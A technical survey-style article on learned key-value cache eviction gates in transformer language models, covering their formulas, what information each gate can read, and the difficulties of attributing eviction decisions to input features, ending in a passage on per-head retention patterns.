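# What learned memory gates in transformers respond to: attributing eviction decisions to input features

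## Caches, gates and feature attribution

A learned memory gate is a small neural network, attached to a transformer language model, that scores each piece of stored context so that the model can keep some pieces and delete the rest. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, process text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and hold a record of every token read so far while they generate an answer. The record grows with the text, so engineers prune it to save memory, using either fixed rules or trained gates. At least one gate is also meant to suppress information that later text has made out of date. Why a trained gate scores one token high and another low is mostly unknown, because the gate learns its scoring rule in training and nobody writes it down.

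### Attention and the key-value cache

At each layer of a transformer a vector, the hidden state, represents each token in its context. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined the operation that moves information between tokens. Learned matrices turn each hidden state into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To process token $t$, the model compares its query with the key of every token up to and including $t$, converts the results into weights, and averages the values with those weights:

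$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} a_{ti}\, v_i, \qquad a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the dot products from growing with $d$. The second formula is a softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one, so one token's weight can rise only if the weights of others fall. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own matrices.

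The sum stops at $t$, so a token never draws on later text. Its key and value therefore never change once the model has computed them, and the model can store them for reuse in the key-value cache. An entry is one token's key and value in one head's cache.

Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates the cache's size as the product of the number of layers, the number of key-value heads per layer, the length of a key, the number of tokens and the bytes per number, doubled because the cache stores both keys and values. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, so each token adds 640 entries, which take up 327,680 bytes. A text of 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB on top of the 140 GB for the model's weights, and a million tokens need 328 GB, more than four H100 accelerators can hold. A larger cache also takes longer to read, and the model reads all of it for every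 new token. Newer designs use less memory per token, although the cache still grows linearly with the length of the text. Qwen3.6-27B uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, and *Minima-KV* (2026) puts its cache at 65,536 bytes per token, or 8 GiB for a 128K-token text.

### Eviction under a budget

Eviction is the permanent deletion of an entry, and the budget is the largest number of entries a head may keep. Budgets can be severe: in one setting of *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026), a budget of 128 entries retains about 0.1% of a 128K-token prompt. Bui, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cache What Lasts*, write eviction into the attention formula with a switch $\alpha_{ti}$ that is 1 while entry $i$ is in the cache at step $t$ and 0 afterwards (they leave out the factor $\sqrt{d}$ for simplicity):

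$$o'_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\alpha_{ti} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{tj} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j)}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{ti} \ge \alpha_{t+1,i}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_{ti} \le M$$

The first condition makes deletion permanent, because a switch at 0 cannot return to 1. The second enforces the budget $M$. The ideal policy keeps $o'_t$ as close as possible to the full-cache output $o_t$ at every step, but searching all possible sets of entries is far too slow, and the right choice depends on future queries. Each head also has its own cache, so one head can delete a token that another keeps.

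*The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives how much eviction changes the attention output. Let $\rho$ be the share of attention that would have gone to the evicted entries, $o_E$ the output those entries would give alone, and $o_S$ the output of the surviving entries. The full cache gives $(1-\rho)\,o_S + \rho\, o_E$. After eviction the output is $o_S$, because the softmax redistributes the missing share among the surviving entries. The difference is $\rho\,(o_E - o_S)$, so a deletion is harmless if later queries would hardly have read the entry or if the surviving entries supply the same content. Gu and colleagues measured $\rho$ at about 0.2, so the loss is not negligible. They argue that a good policy should look for redundancy, meaning content that the rest of the cache can still supply, and that many existing rules instead measure relevance to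 recent queries.

### Hand-written rules and learned gates

The simplest rule keeps only the most recent tokens, and it fails badly. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran Llama-2-13B over a 65,000-token book with room for 1,024 tokens in the cache. Perplexity, which rises as a model's next-token predictions get worse, was 5,158 with only the latest tokens and 5.40 with the book's first four tokens plus the latest 1,020. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content. Attention weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant, and Xiao and colleagues propose that trained models put the surplus on the opening tokens. They call these tokens attention sinks. Deleting them removes a large part of the softmax denominator and distorts every other weight.

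Another family of rules uses attention itself. *H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a rule that adds up the attention each cached token has received so far and keeps the tokens with the highest totals, the "heavy hitters", along with a set of recent tokens. The rule is based on the observation that in almost all layers of OPT, an older family of language models, more than 95% of attention weights were negligible, meaning under one percent of the largest weight in their row. In the worked example, the cache has a budget of three entries. After the fourth decoding step, the rule evicts the third token because it has accumulated too little attention, and no later step can read it.

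However, past attention is a doubtful guide to which cached entries the model will need later. *AvoKV-E* (2026) tested this directly on 892 entries from five mathematical reasoning traces, replaying the next eight steps with and without each entry and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Recent attention alone did not separate damaging deletions from safe ones. The paper concludes that a rule based only on attention treats "not yet read" as "not useful".

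A learned gate replaces the fixed criterion with a trained function that gives each entry a retention score, and the lowest-scoring entries are evicted first. The gates of Bui and colleagues (TRIM-KV) and of Gu and colleagues (part of a system called IndexMem++) both compute this score from the token's hidden state. Gu and colleagues compared several methods on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks, removing 75% of Qwen3-8B's cache before giving the model the question. At 8K tokens, the full cache scored 93.9. SnapKV, a rule based on recent attention, scored 35.1, and KeyDiff, a rule that favours keys unlike the others, scored 67.1. TRIM-KV scored 80.3. IndexMem++ scored 90.1, helped by summaries of evicted entries and an uneven split of the budget among heads. DMA, a learned score that Gu and colleagues adapted for eviction, reached only 41.8, so training does not guarantee good results.

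The better gates evidently use information that the fixed rules miss, but the reason for an eviction is no longer apparent. A recent-window rule evicts an entry because of its age, and H2O evicts one because of its attention total. A gate that reads a hidden state takes thousands of numbers as input, and its designers do not know in advance which of them matter.

### Values that later text replaces

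One short sequence, from Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024), in *Selective Attention Improves Transformer*, makes the problem of outdated information concrete:

```
y=7; x=1; x=3; z=5; x=?
```

The right answer is 3, the current value of x. The 1 is a superseded value, meaning that a later statement has replaced it. The values of y and z are also current, but this question does not need them. Standard attention has no built-in way to cancel the older assignment. The query about x can match both assignments, and a token at `x=3` cannot, within the same layer, reduce what later tokens read from `x=1`. Leviathan and colleagues changed the attention formula to let a token do this, and in their trained model each assignment masked the earlier assignments to the same variable. The modified model easily learned a general solution to the task, while a standard transformer did not.

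Earlier values of an item can cause errors in recalling its current value, an effect known in the psychology of memory as proactive interference. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) proposes SleepGate, a system to reduce these errors using a gate trained to give superseded entries low scores.

The sequence also shows that an eviction is easy to misread. If each assignment is one entry and the budget is three, a recent window drops `y=7` and keeps the outdated `x=1`. A rule that keeps the first and the two latest entries drops `x=1` instead, so it appears to respond to whether a value is outdated. But if the first two assignments are swapped, so that the text begins `x=1; y=7`, the same rule keeps the outdated `x=1` and drops the current `y=7`. The rule responds only to position, and in the original order the outdated entry happened to be in the position it drops. A learned gate can produce the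 same coincidence, so a list of what it dropped is weak evidence about why.

If eviction is judged by how closely the output matches the full-cache output, dropping a superseded value such as `x=1` is harmless only when the full-cache model already ignores it. When the old value misleads the model, evicting it improves the output, but the improvement counts as an error by that standard. Training a gate purely to imitate the full-cache model therefore does little to teach it about supersession in the cases where superseded values do the most harm.

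### Feature attribution and three meanings of "feature"

Feature attribution is the division of a model's output among the inputs that produced it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it as splitting a single prediction $f(x)$ into one contribution $\phi_i$ per feature. Many methods measure the contributions against a reference input $x'$ and require that they add up:

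$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_i \phi_i$$

For a memory gate, the output to be attributed is the retention score. Suppose a gate computes this score as 1 − 0.1 × age − 0.6 × flag, where age counts assignments back from the question and the flag is 1 for a superseded value. When the question about x arrives, `x=1` has age 3 and flag 1, so its score is 0.1. Compared with a brand-new, unflagged entry, whose score is 1, it falls short by 0.9, of which 0.3 comes from age and 0.6 from the flag. Compared with an unflagged entry of the same age, the whole shortfall comes from the flag. Both attributions are correct for the reference used. Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that every attribution method depends on assumptions such as this choice of reference. They also warn against reading an attribution as a causal effect, which is the change that would result from intervening on the feature.

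The word "feature" has at least three meanings in this area, and an answer in one sense may be no answer in another.

A feature can be a named input. For each cache entry, SleepGate's gate receives the stored key and value, the entry's age, a vector meant to identify which item the entry concerns, a flag for whether the entry has been superseded, the attention it has received so far, and a summary of recent context. Attribution then means dividing the gate's score among these inputs, which are already labeled.

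In research on the internals of language models, a feature is more often a direction in the hidden state. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers also use the word for single neurons, elements of a learned dictionary and parts of a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature more broadly as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. A direction that separated the hidden states of superseded values from those of current ones would meet this definition, provided that moving a hidden state along it also changed what the model did. Such a direction has no label, so researchers have to find it and then show that it represents what they think it does. It may also be only one of several ways the model encodes the concept.

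In the remaining sense, an input feature is an earlier token of the text. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives tokens as the standard example of features in language, and distinguishes feature attribution from attribution to training data or parts of the network. A hidden state carries information about the text before it, so one can trace a gate's score back to particular words. For example, the score of the 3 in `x=3` might depend partly on an earlier `x=1`. If the gate reads only the hidden state of the 1, the score of the 1 cannot depend on `x=3`, because the model computed that hidden state before `x=3` appeared.

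### The question as SleepGate left it

Xie's March 2026 paper ends with a list of future directions, the last of which is to analyse what the gate learns, or "which features drive eviction decisions", in order to understand how transformers represent current and outdated information and tell them apart. This combines a question about the gate with one about the transformer, and answering one does not necessarily answer the other.

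In SleepGate, a separate module compares entries and sets the supersession flag when a later entry is similar enough, and part of the training rewards the gate for agreeing with the flag. An attribution study that found the flag accounts for most of the score would therefore confirm that this training worked, but it would reveal little about whether the transformer marks outdated values in its own hidden states. A gate that reads only hidden states would be more informative, because any information it used would have to be in them already. The phrase "eviction decisions" is also inaccurate for the SleepGate experiments, which used a transformer with 793,000 parameters, because low scores reduced the attention paid to an entry but did not delete it.

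As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published attribution study of SleepGate's gate or any other gate trained to drop superseded values. The only direct evidence on learned gates is one gradient analysis of a gate's scores and several descriptions of what gates keep. Gu and colleagues (November 2026) provide one of these descriptions. They checked which entries survived in their cache but did not attribute the scores to inputs. The other evidence on Xie's question is indirect, and much of it comes from experiments on models without gates.

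## What a gate can read and what its score decides

An eviction can depend only on information that reaches the gate, so the gate's formula rules out some answers to Xie's question without an experiment. The formula also determines whether a score's absolute size matters or only its rank among other scores. Below, $i$ is the position of the token that wrote an entry, $t$ is the position of the token the model is currently processing, $h_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at the gate's layer, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

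### Gates that score an entry once

A creation-time gate takes its input from what the model had read when it wrote the entry. Sukhbaatar, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Memories are Created Equal*, introduced an early one, Expire-Span, which predicts a lifetime for each entry:

$$e_i = L\,\sigma(w \cdot h_i + b), \qquad r_{ti} = e_i - (t-i)$$

Here $L$ is the maximum lifetime, and $w$ and $b$ are learned parameters. The remaining span $r_{ti}$ falls by one with each new token, and after it runs out the model permanently deletes the entry. All heads in a layer share one lifetime per token. A penalty on the sum of lifetimes shortens the lifetimes of entries that contribute little to the task.

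TRIM-KV, the gate of Bui and colleagues, predicts a rate of decay instead of an expiry date:

$$\beta_i = \sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(h_i) + b), \qquad \text{score}_{ti} = \beta_i^{\,t-i}$$

The MLP is a small feed-forward network, which a single linear layer can replace. Every entry starts with a score of 1, which decays more slowly the closer $\beta_i$ is to 1. Each layer and head has its own $\beta_i$ for the token.

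The IndexMem++ gate of Gu and colleagues adds a starting magnitude $m_i$ to the decay:

$$s_{ti} = m_i + \frac{t-i}{\tau} \log \beta_i, \qquad \log \beta_i \le 0$$

A two-layer network computes $m_i$ and $\log \beta_i$ from $h_i$, and the constant $\tau$ sets the time scale. The logarithm of a TRIM-KV score has the same form, with $m_i = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, so the two gates differ mainly in whether entries can start with different scores.

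Dynamic Memory Sparsification (DMS), a 2025 method that later papers compare against, most likely belongs in this group too. Gu and colleagues describe it as sampling each entry's keep-or-drop decision independently. Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) note in *State Space Attention* that it chooses separately for every layer and head. Such independent decisions do not weigh an old entry against a newer one that replaces it.

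### Gates that draw on later text

Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, gave every new token a forget gate, $f_t = \sigma(w \cdot x_t + b)$, where $x_t$ is the layer's input for that token. The new token multiplies the unnormalized attention weight of everything before it by $f_t$. By step $t$, entry $i$ has collected one factor from each token after it, which amounts to adding a bias to its attention logit, the number that goes into the softmax:

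$$D_{ti} = \sum_{l=i+1}^{t} \log f_l = c_t - c_i, \qquad c_t = \sum_{l=1}^{t} \log f_l$$

The model fades entries in this way but deletes none.

The Selective Attention of Leviathan and colleagues lets a token aim at a particular earlier entry. A number $S_{ki} \ge 0$ expresses how strongly token $k$ masks entry $i$. It comes from the attention logits of an existing head, so the method adds no parameters, and negative values become zero. The total mask on an entry is

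$$F_{ti} = \sum_{k=i+1}^{t-1} S_{ki}$$

The model subtracts $F_{ti}$ from the logit of entry $i$ and, once the cache exceeds its budget, drops the entry with the largest total $F_{ti}$. No token can mask itself or the first token of the text. Because $S_{ki}$ is never negative, an entry's total can increase but never decrease.

Çakar and Pehlevan's State Space Attention stores tokens in chunks, which are 16 tokens long in the 400-million-parameter version. When the memory is full and a new chunk is due to enter, a small transformer reads the token embeddings of the stored chunks, the new chunk and the most recent text. It gives the new chunk and every stored chunk a fresh score, and the system discards the chunk with the lowest score. All layers and heads share the same scores.

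A gate can also make its decisions after the whole prompt is available. *In-context KV-Cache Eviction for LLMs via Attention-Gate* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) places a small attention layer before the model's own. This added layer exchanges information among all tokens of the prompt, then marks each token as kept or evicted for each head. It does not run while the model generates text, so a later correction can affect whether an earlier value is kept only if the correction is in the prompt.

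SleepGate's gate is a two-layer network over the seven inputs from the previous section. The stored key and value never change, and the entry's age changes with time but not with content. The other four inputs depend on what comes after the entry. Later queries add to its attention total. The summary of recent context moves on with the text. The vector that identifies the item averages keys from a window on both sides of the token, so it takes in a few later tokens. The supersession flag $u_i$ depends on later text most directly:

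$$u_i = 1 \ \text{ if some later entry } j \text{ has } \cos(z_i, z_j) > \delta, \qquad u_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $z_i$ is the identifying vector and $\delta$ is a threshold. Restating the same value would also set the flag, even though nothing had gone out of date.

NAMM, the gate behind the one published gradient analysis, reads the attention that an entry has received, which also depends on later tokens.

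| Gate | Reads | Sets the score | Can later content reorder two old entries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expire-Span | the token's hidden state, age | once, at writing | No |
| TRIM-KV | the token's hidden state, age | once, then decays with age | No |
| IndexMem++ | the token's hidden state, age | once, then decays with age | No |
| DMS | probably the token's own representation | probably once | Probably not |
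| Forgetting Transformer | the inputs of all later tokens | at every token | No |
| Selective Attention | later tokens' queries, matched with the entry's key | at every token | Yes |
| Attention-Gate | the whole prompt | once, before generation starts | Yes, within the prompt |
| State Space Attention | stored chunks, the new chunk, recent text | at every eviction | Yes |
| SleepGate | seven inputs, four of which depend on later text | at every "sleep" cycle | Yes |

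### The limit on creation-time gates

If two texts are identical up to token $n$ and differ afterwards, the hidden state $h_i$ is the same in both at every layer for every $i \le n$, because it doesn't depend on later tokens. A creation-time gate computes a lifetime, decay rate or magnitude from $h_i$, and its score depends only on that quantity and the entry's age. Entry $i$ therefore has the same score in both texts at any given step, even if only one text later overwrites the value that the entry records.

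The limit extends to the order of entries. Compare two short texts:

```
y=7; x=1; x=3
y=7; x=1; y=3
```

The superseded value is `x=1` in the upper text and `y=7` in the lower one. Both entries come before the point where the texts diverge, so a creation-time gate gives each entry the same score in both texts. If it has to evict one of the two, it evicts the same one in both texts, so in one of them it deletes the current value and keeps the superseded one. More training or a larger gate cannot change this, because the score is computed without the text that shows which value is superseded.

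A creation-time gate can still evict superseded values more often than current ones. It can learn which kinds of value tend to be replaced. A running total is more likely to go out of date than a date of birth, and the hidden state probably distinguishes them. Decay also helps, because older values have had more time to be superseded. A new entry's score can also depend on earlier text, and a high score for the 3 in `x=3` makes the cache more likely to evict something else. But it evicts whichever old entry already had the lowest score, which may not be the old value of `x`. A tally showing that the gate mostly drops outdated values would be evidence that it uses these indirect cues, and a pair of texts like the one above would expose them.

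The Forgetting Transformer does use later content, and yet it has the same blind spot. For an older entry $i$ and a newer entry $j$, the difference between their biases is

$$D_{ti} - D_{tj} = (c_t - c_i) - (c_t - c_j) = c_j - c_i = \sum_{l=i+1}^{j} \log f_l \le 0$$

The terms for tokens after $j$ cancel. If the forget gate at `x=3` is 0.1, the unnormalized weights of `x=1` and `y=7` both fall to a tenth of what they were, so their ratio stays the same. The bias never favors the older entry, so a cache that evicted by this bias alone would behave exactly like a recent-window rule. Heads can forget at different speeds. Lin and colleagues show one head with strong decay that attends to nearby tokens and another with weak decay that attends across the whole context. Within a head, only the match between query and key can pick out one old entry over another.

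For Selective Attention, the corresponding difference is $\sum_k (S_{ki} - S_{kj})$, where the sum also includes later tokens. The token `x=3` can add to the mask on `x=1` without adding to the mask on `y=7`. State Space Attention can do the same by reordering the two at its next eviction, and SleepGate can do so through the flag.

A gate with access to later text does not necessarily use it. In an ablation by Çakar and Pehlevan, scorers that rated each chunk only once learned a retrieval task, as the full recipe sometimes did, and they do not claim that rescoring helps. The comparison is weak because most settings had only two runs. The task was also to find one statement among distractors, for which a good guess when the text is first stored can be enough. Rescoring should matter when values are overwritten, but the ablation did not isolate that case.

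### Score, rank, eviction and effect

Attribution for a memory gate can target an entry's score, its rank among the scores in its head, its eviction, or the effect of that eviction on the model's output. The score is the simplest to study because it is the direct output of a known function. Rank also depends on the scores of other entries. Eviction under a budget does too, so an entry with the same score can be kept in one text and evicted in another. Attention-Gate and the hard-deletion version of SleepGate compare each score with a fixed threshold, so an entry's own score determines whether it is evicted. The effect on the output also depends on later queries, which no gate controls.

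A feature can affect one of these targets without affecting another. It may lower an entry's score by a large amount without changing the entry's rank. It may change the order of two entries far from the cutoff without changing which entries are evicted. And a feature that causes an eviction may not change the output.

For gates that work inside the softmax, even the score is less informative than it looks. During training, the simplest form of the gate of Gu and colleagues adds the score to the attention logit. Writing $\ell_{ti}$ for the logit, the weight of entry $i$ becomes

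$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(\ell_{ti} + s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_{tj} + s_j)}$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every score in the head multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $e^c$, which cancels. The attention weights and the list of highest-scoring entries therefore stay the same. For example, scores of 2 and 1 have the same effect as scores of 102 and 101. Training cannot determine the overall level of the scores either, because the gradients of the loss with respect to a head's scores sum to zero in the final version of the method.

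Scores from different heads are not comparable. Suppose one head gives two entries scores of 2.0 and 1.0, and a second head gives scores of 5.0 and 4.5. A shared ranking would evict from the first head. Subtracting 4 from both of the second head's scores would not change how that head works, but the scores would become 1.0 and 0.5, and the shared ranking would evict from the second head instead. For this reason, Gu and colleagues divide the budget among heads by the share of attention that each head's top entries retain. In a pilot with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, this division raised the RULER score from 58.86 to 67.60. Shuffling the same budgets among the heads gave 57.14, so the gain came from matching budgets to heads.

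Some gates constrain the absolute level of their scores. Every TRIM-KV entry starts with a score of 1, and training penalizes a total score above the budget. SleepGate's alignment loss pushes scores towards 0 or 1. In gates with a fixed threshold, a score's absolute value matters because it is compared with that threshold. Even with these gates, eviction under a budget depends on how scores compare within a head.

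An attribution study should therefore explain the difference between two entries' scores in the same head. Suppose a gate's score is $3p + 0.5q$, where $p$ is 1 throughout any text that contains source code and $q$ is 1 for tokens that are numbers. In a program, a number scores 3.5 and any other token scores 3.0. Attribution against an all-zero reference assigns most of the number's score to $p$, which has no influence on which entry is evicted. Attributing the 0.5 difference between the two entries assigns all of it to $q$. SleepGate's summary of recent context raises the same issue because it is identical for all entries at a given moment and can affect their order only by interacting with other inputs.

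In the previous section's additive formula, this means using the surviving entry's input as the reference $x'$. The lowest-scoring surviving entry is a natural choice, because the evicted entry would have had to outscore it to stay.

### Gates that rank nothing

The same cancellation can ruin a gate during training. Gu and colleagues first trained theirs on the usual next-token loss, with the original model frozen. The loss fell throughout, but the gate's scores stayed nearly constant. A constant score exactly reproduces ordinary attention, which the frozen model's weights are adapted to, so the loss did little to push the scores apart. At inference, the cutoff then fell among nearly tied scores, which made the choice of what to evict arbitrary. With a quarter of the full cache, the model scored 4.33 on RULER, against 70.01 without eviction.

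The remedy was to make ordinary attention unreachable. The opening tokens and a window of recent ones keep a gate value of 1, and all other entries share a fixed total of 256, about 3% of what they would need for full weight. An entry can then gain only at the expense of others. This raised the score to 44.86. A change of loss raised it again, to 58.86. Gu and colleagues split the error signal of the next-token loss into two parts:

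$$p^{\text{gated}} - e = (p^{\text{gated}} - p^{\text{full}}) + (p^{\text{full}} - e)$$

Here $p^{\text{gated}}$ and $p^{\text{full}}$ are the predicted next-token probabilities with and without the gate, and $e$ assigns probability 1 to the actual next token. They treat the second part, the full-cache model's own error, as noise that a gate cannot reduce, and they remove it by training the gate to match the full-cache predictions. But as the previous section explained, a gate can correct some of those errors when they involve superseded values, and training it to imitate the full-cache model does not teach it to do so. RULER mostly tests recall of stated facts, so its scores would not show these uncorrected errors.

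A falling training loss therefore doesn't prove that a gate has learned anything worth explaining. An attribution method will also return numbers for a collapsed gate, but they would describe tiny score differences that happen to break ties. Before attributing eviction decisions to input features, a study needs to check that the scores are well separated at the cutoff and that evicting by score works better than evicting at random.

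### A two-entry example

Suppose a head with a TRIM-KV gate has to drop one of two entries. Entry A has $\beta = 0.99$ and is 100 tokens old, and entry B has $\beta = 0.95$ and is 10 tokens old. Their scores are

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.366, \qquad 0.95^{10} \approx 0.599$$

A is evicted, although the gate assigned it the slower decay. At equal age, B would be evicted instead. For example, when both are 10 tokens old, A scores 0.904 and B scores 0.599.

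On a logarithmic scale, A trails B by 0.492, and we can split this difference between the two inputs by changing B's inputs to A's one at a time. Giving B the decay rate of A adds 0.412, and then ageing it by 90 tokens subtracts 0.904. In the reverse order, ageing subtracts 4.616 and the change of rate adds 4.124. In both orders, age caused the eviction and the decay rate worked against it, but the sizes differ by a factor of five for age and ten for the rate. Age and rate multiply each other in the exponent, so no single split is the correct one. Anyone reporting on such a gate would have to state which order or average they used.

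Which entry is evicted also depends on when the budget forces a choice. The logarithms of the scores are straight lines in $t$ with different slopes, so they cross at most once, here between 11 and 12 tokens later. Twelve tokens later, B would have been evicted instead. Because deletion is permanent, A cannot return when its score would have overtaken B's. Gu and colleagues point out that decay rates which differ between entries therefore conflict with irreversible eviction. In their pilot, switching the decay off raised the RULER score from 67.60 to 69.27, but they kept the decay because it gives the scores a stable age scale. Expire-Span avoids this conflict because all its remaining spans shrink at the same speed, so their order never changes.

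Now let A be the 1 in `x=1` and B the 3 in `x=3`. The gate has correctly evicted the superseded value and kept the current one. But with the same decay rates and ages, it would also have evicted A if B had been assigned to a different variable, so this eviction doesn't show that the gate detected the reassignment of `x`.

### Soft gates and hard deletion

As scores change, the set of surviving entries stays constant except at sudden jumps, so deletion provides no useful gradient. Designers therefore train with a smooth substitute and switch to deletion afterwards. In training, Expire-Span lowers an expired entry's weight linearly from 1 to 0 before removing it. TRIM-KV multiplies the unnormalized attention weight by $\beta_i^{t-i}$. IndexMem++ adds its scores to the logits in training, but at inference it uses them only to rank entries, and the survivors get their full weight. SleepGate's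 experiments kept a soft bias of $5 \log r_i$, where $r_i$ is the score, instead of switching to deletion, so an entry with a score of 0.01 keeps one ten-billionth of its unnormalized weight.

A soft gate resembles deletion only if it acts on the attention logits, before the softmax. Suppose two entries have attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the gate closes completely on the heavier one. If the gate acts on the logit, the remaining entry gets a weight of 1, as it would after a real deletion. If the gate multiplies the value after the softmax, the closed entry still takes up 0.6 of the attention, so the output is only 0.4 times the remaining value. Gu and colleagues conclude that an eviction gate belongs inside the softmax.

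Li (2026) argues in *Sigmoid Attention as a Better Substrate for Learned KV Cache Eviction* that the softmax itself makes the switch to deletion harder, because suppressing one token changes the weight of all the others. In sigmoid attention, each weight is computed independently and the weights need not sum to one. Li trained small GPT-2-style models with both kinds of attention and the same gate, then deleted every entry whose gate value fell below a threshold. With standard position encoding, the sigmoid model lost 19.8% of its entries and had a perplexity of 22.42, against 22.44 for the same architecture without a gate. The softmax model lost 19.2% and had a perplexity of 22.51, against 22.08 without a gate. At the same cache size, the H2O rule did better than the gate on the softmax model, with a perplexity of 22.15.

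Deletion may explain only a small part of the softmax gate's deficit. Switching from soft gating to deletion raised its perplexity by 0.08 on validation data, while its gap to the ungated model was 0.44 on test data, so most of that gap probably came from training with the gate. Renormalization also cannot be purely an artefact of soft gating, since real deletion under softmax redistributes attention too. Li's results show that a gate's soft and hard behaviour need to be measured separately, and that how closely they agree depends on the attention mechanism around the gate.

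The gap matters for attribution because a gradient taken through a soft gate measures the effect of slightly changing a chunk's weight, not of removing the chunk. Çakar and Pehlevan faced this problem in training, where a gradient through surviving chunks gives no information about chunks already discarded. They added a procedure called recovery, which replays an example after a wrong answer with a discarded chunk kept, and rewards the scorer if the answer improves. In their tests at 400 million parameters, both runs that used recovery but skipped the soft phase learned retrieval, and neither of the two runs without recovery did. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea that slightly reducing a chunk's weight is a poor approximation of removing it.

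The gate's inputs also differ between training and use. Gu and colleagues train their gate on hidden states computed with the full context available, but in use the gate reads hidden states computed after earlier evictions have removed entries from the cache. Attribution on full-cache hidden states may therefore describe the gate under conditions it does not meet in use. Gu and colleagues propose training on hidden states computed after evictions as future work.

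### Eviction without loss of information

One head may evict a token that others keep. When Çakar and Pehlevan trained DMS as a comparison, each head kept 344 tokens on average, but the 96 heads across all layers together held keys and values from about 4,480 different tokens. Anyone who claims that the model has dropped a value therefore needs to specify which heads dropped it.

Information can also move from a token into other cache entries, because later tokens attend to it while it is cached, and their hidden states, keys and values can carry part of its content. Çakar and Pehlevan tested this with questions about statements hidden in simple stories. When the model had evicted the chunk containing the answer but still held a chunk it had processed while that source was available, it answered 63.1% of the questions exactly. When the information had to pass through one more chunk, it answered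 46.8%. These cases were rare in that setting, making up 2.9% and 1.3% of the examples respectively. Gu and colleagues expect isolated facts such as passwords to depend on their original entries, because nothing else in the text repeats them.

Long chains of reasoning seem to be far more redundant. Gu and colleagues tested a method that protects the problem statement and keeps a random selection of everything else. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it solved 86.9% with 1,024 entries per head, compared with 83.2% for the full cache. The random method needed longer answers, and on harder competition problems it fell far behind the full cache, solving 38.8% against 70.0% even with twice as many entries. Still, most of the individual evictions in the easier set must have been harmless, regardless of why the entries were evicted.

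IndexMem++ deliberately preserves evicted content in its long-document tests. It groups the evicted entries by similarity, averages the keys and values in each group, and puts up to 64 of these averages back into the cache. At most layers, the contribution from these averages closely matches the direction of what the evicted entries would have contributed, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.96. The averaging does not separate entries that the gate dropped as redundant from entries that are out of date.

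This survival is a drawback for superseded values. A gate can evict `x=1` because of `x=3` only after the model has processed `x=3` with the old value still in memory, so the new entry may carry a trace of the old value. If the model still answers 1 after the eviction, the gate may have evicted the right entry too late, or other heads may have kept a copy. An experiment can distinguish these possibilities by deleting the old entry from every head before the model reads `x=3` and comparing the model's answer with the one it gives when the deletion happens later.

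## Reading the scores: what learned gates keep and drop

Researchers have mostly studied trained gates by printing a gate's scores beside the words of a text or listing the entries that survive in the cache. None of the studies below sorted tokens by whether later text had replaced them, so they offer only indirect evidence on Xie's question.

### Words, spaces and full stops

The oldest of these studies is Sukhbaatar and colleagues' 2021 work on Expire-Span. In one of their constructed tasks, an agent sees a red or blue object, walks down a corridor and must choose the door of the same color. Expire-Span models did well with very small memories, however long the corridor was. The color appears only at the start, so a successful model must have kept it in some form while the navigation steps expired. We can't make the same inference from a model's success on ordinary text. In the paper's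 example passages, the tokens with long lifetimes included names of entities, spaces, newlines and section titles.

Bui and colleagues trained TRIM-KV gates for Qwen3-4B on mathematical reasoning and then inspected them. The example they show is the first problem of AIME24, a set of competition problems from 2024. Averaged over all layers and heads, the retention scores were high for words that matter to the problem, such as "shop", "walk" and "minutes", and for the special marker that opens the text. Whitespace and punctuation scored low and soon left the cache. They conclude that the scores agree with human intuition. This is only one problem, from the same domain as the training data, so it cannot show how general the pattern is.

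In the two displays, Expire-Span kept whitespace and TRIM-KV dropped it. The difference probably arises because a cache entry stores more than the character it is named after. In a character-level model, a space marks the end of a word, and the hidden state there can summarize that word. A space has less to add when most tokens are already whole words. Token type is therefore a poor description of what a gate has kept, since the same type can hold different information in different models.

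How training begins also affects what a high TRIM-KV score means. Bui and colleagues initialize the gate's bias at 18, so every entry starts with a $\beta$ of about 0.99999998 and practically never fades. The penalty on cache size then pushes scores down. A token can keep a high score because lowering it would harm predictions, or because the token resembles others whose scores can't be lowered without harming predictions.

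### What an average over heads hides

Individual heads behaved very differently from the average. Some kept mostly recent tokens, in windows of various widths. Others retained the problem statement, numbers and operators, or small words such as "wait" and "let". Some heads tended to keep the full stop and discard other tokens. Bui and colleagues hypothesize that full stops in these heads summarize the preceding sentence. Recency windows were more common in early layers, and attention sinks in later ones.

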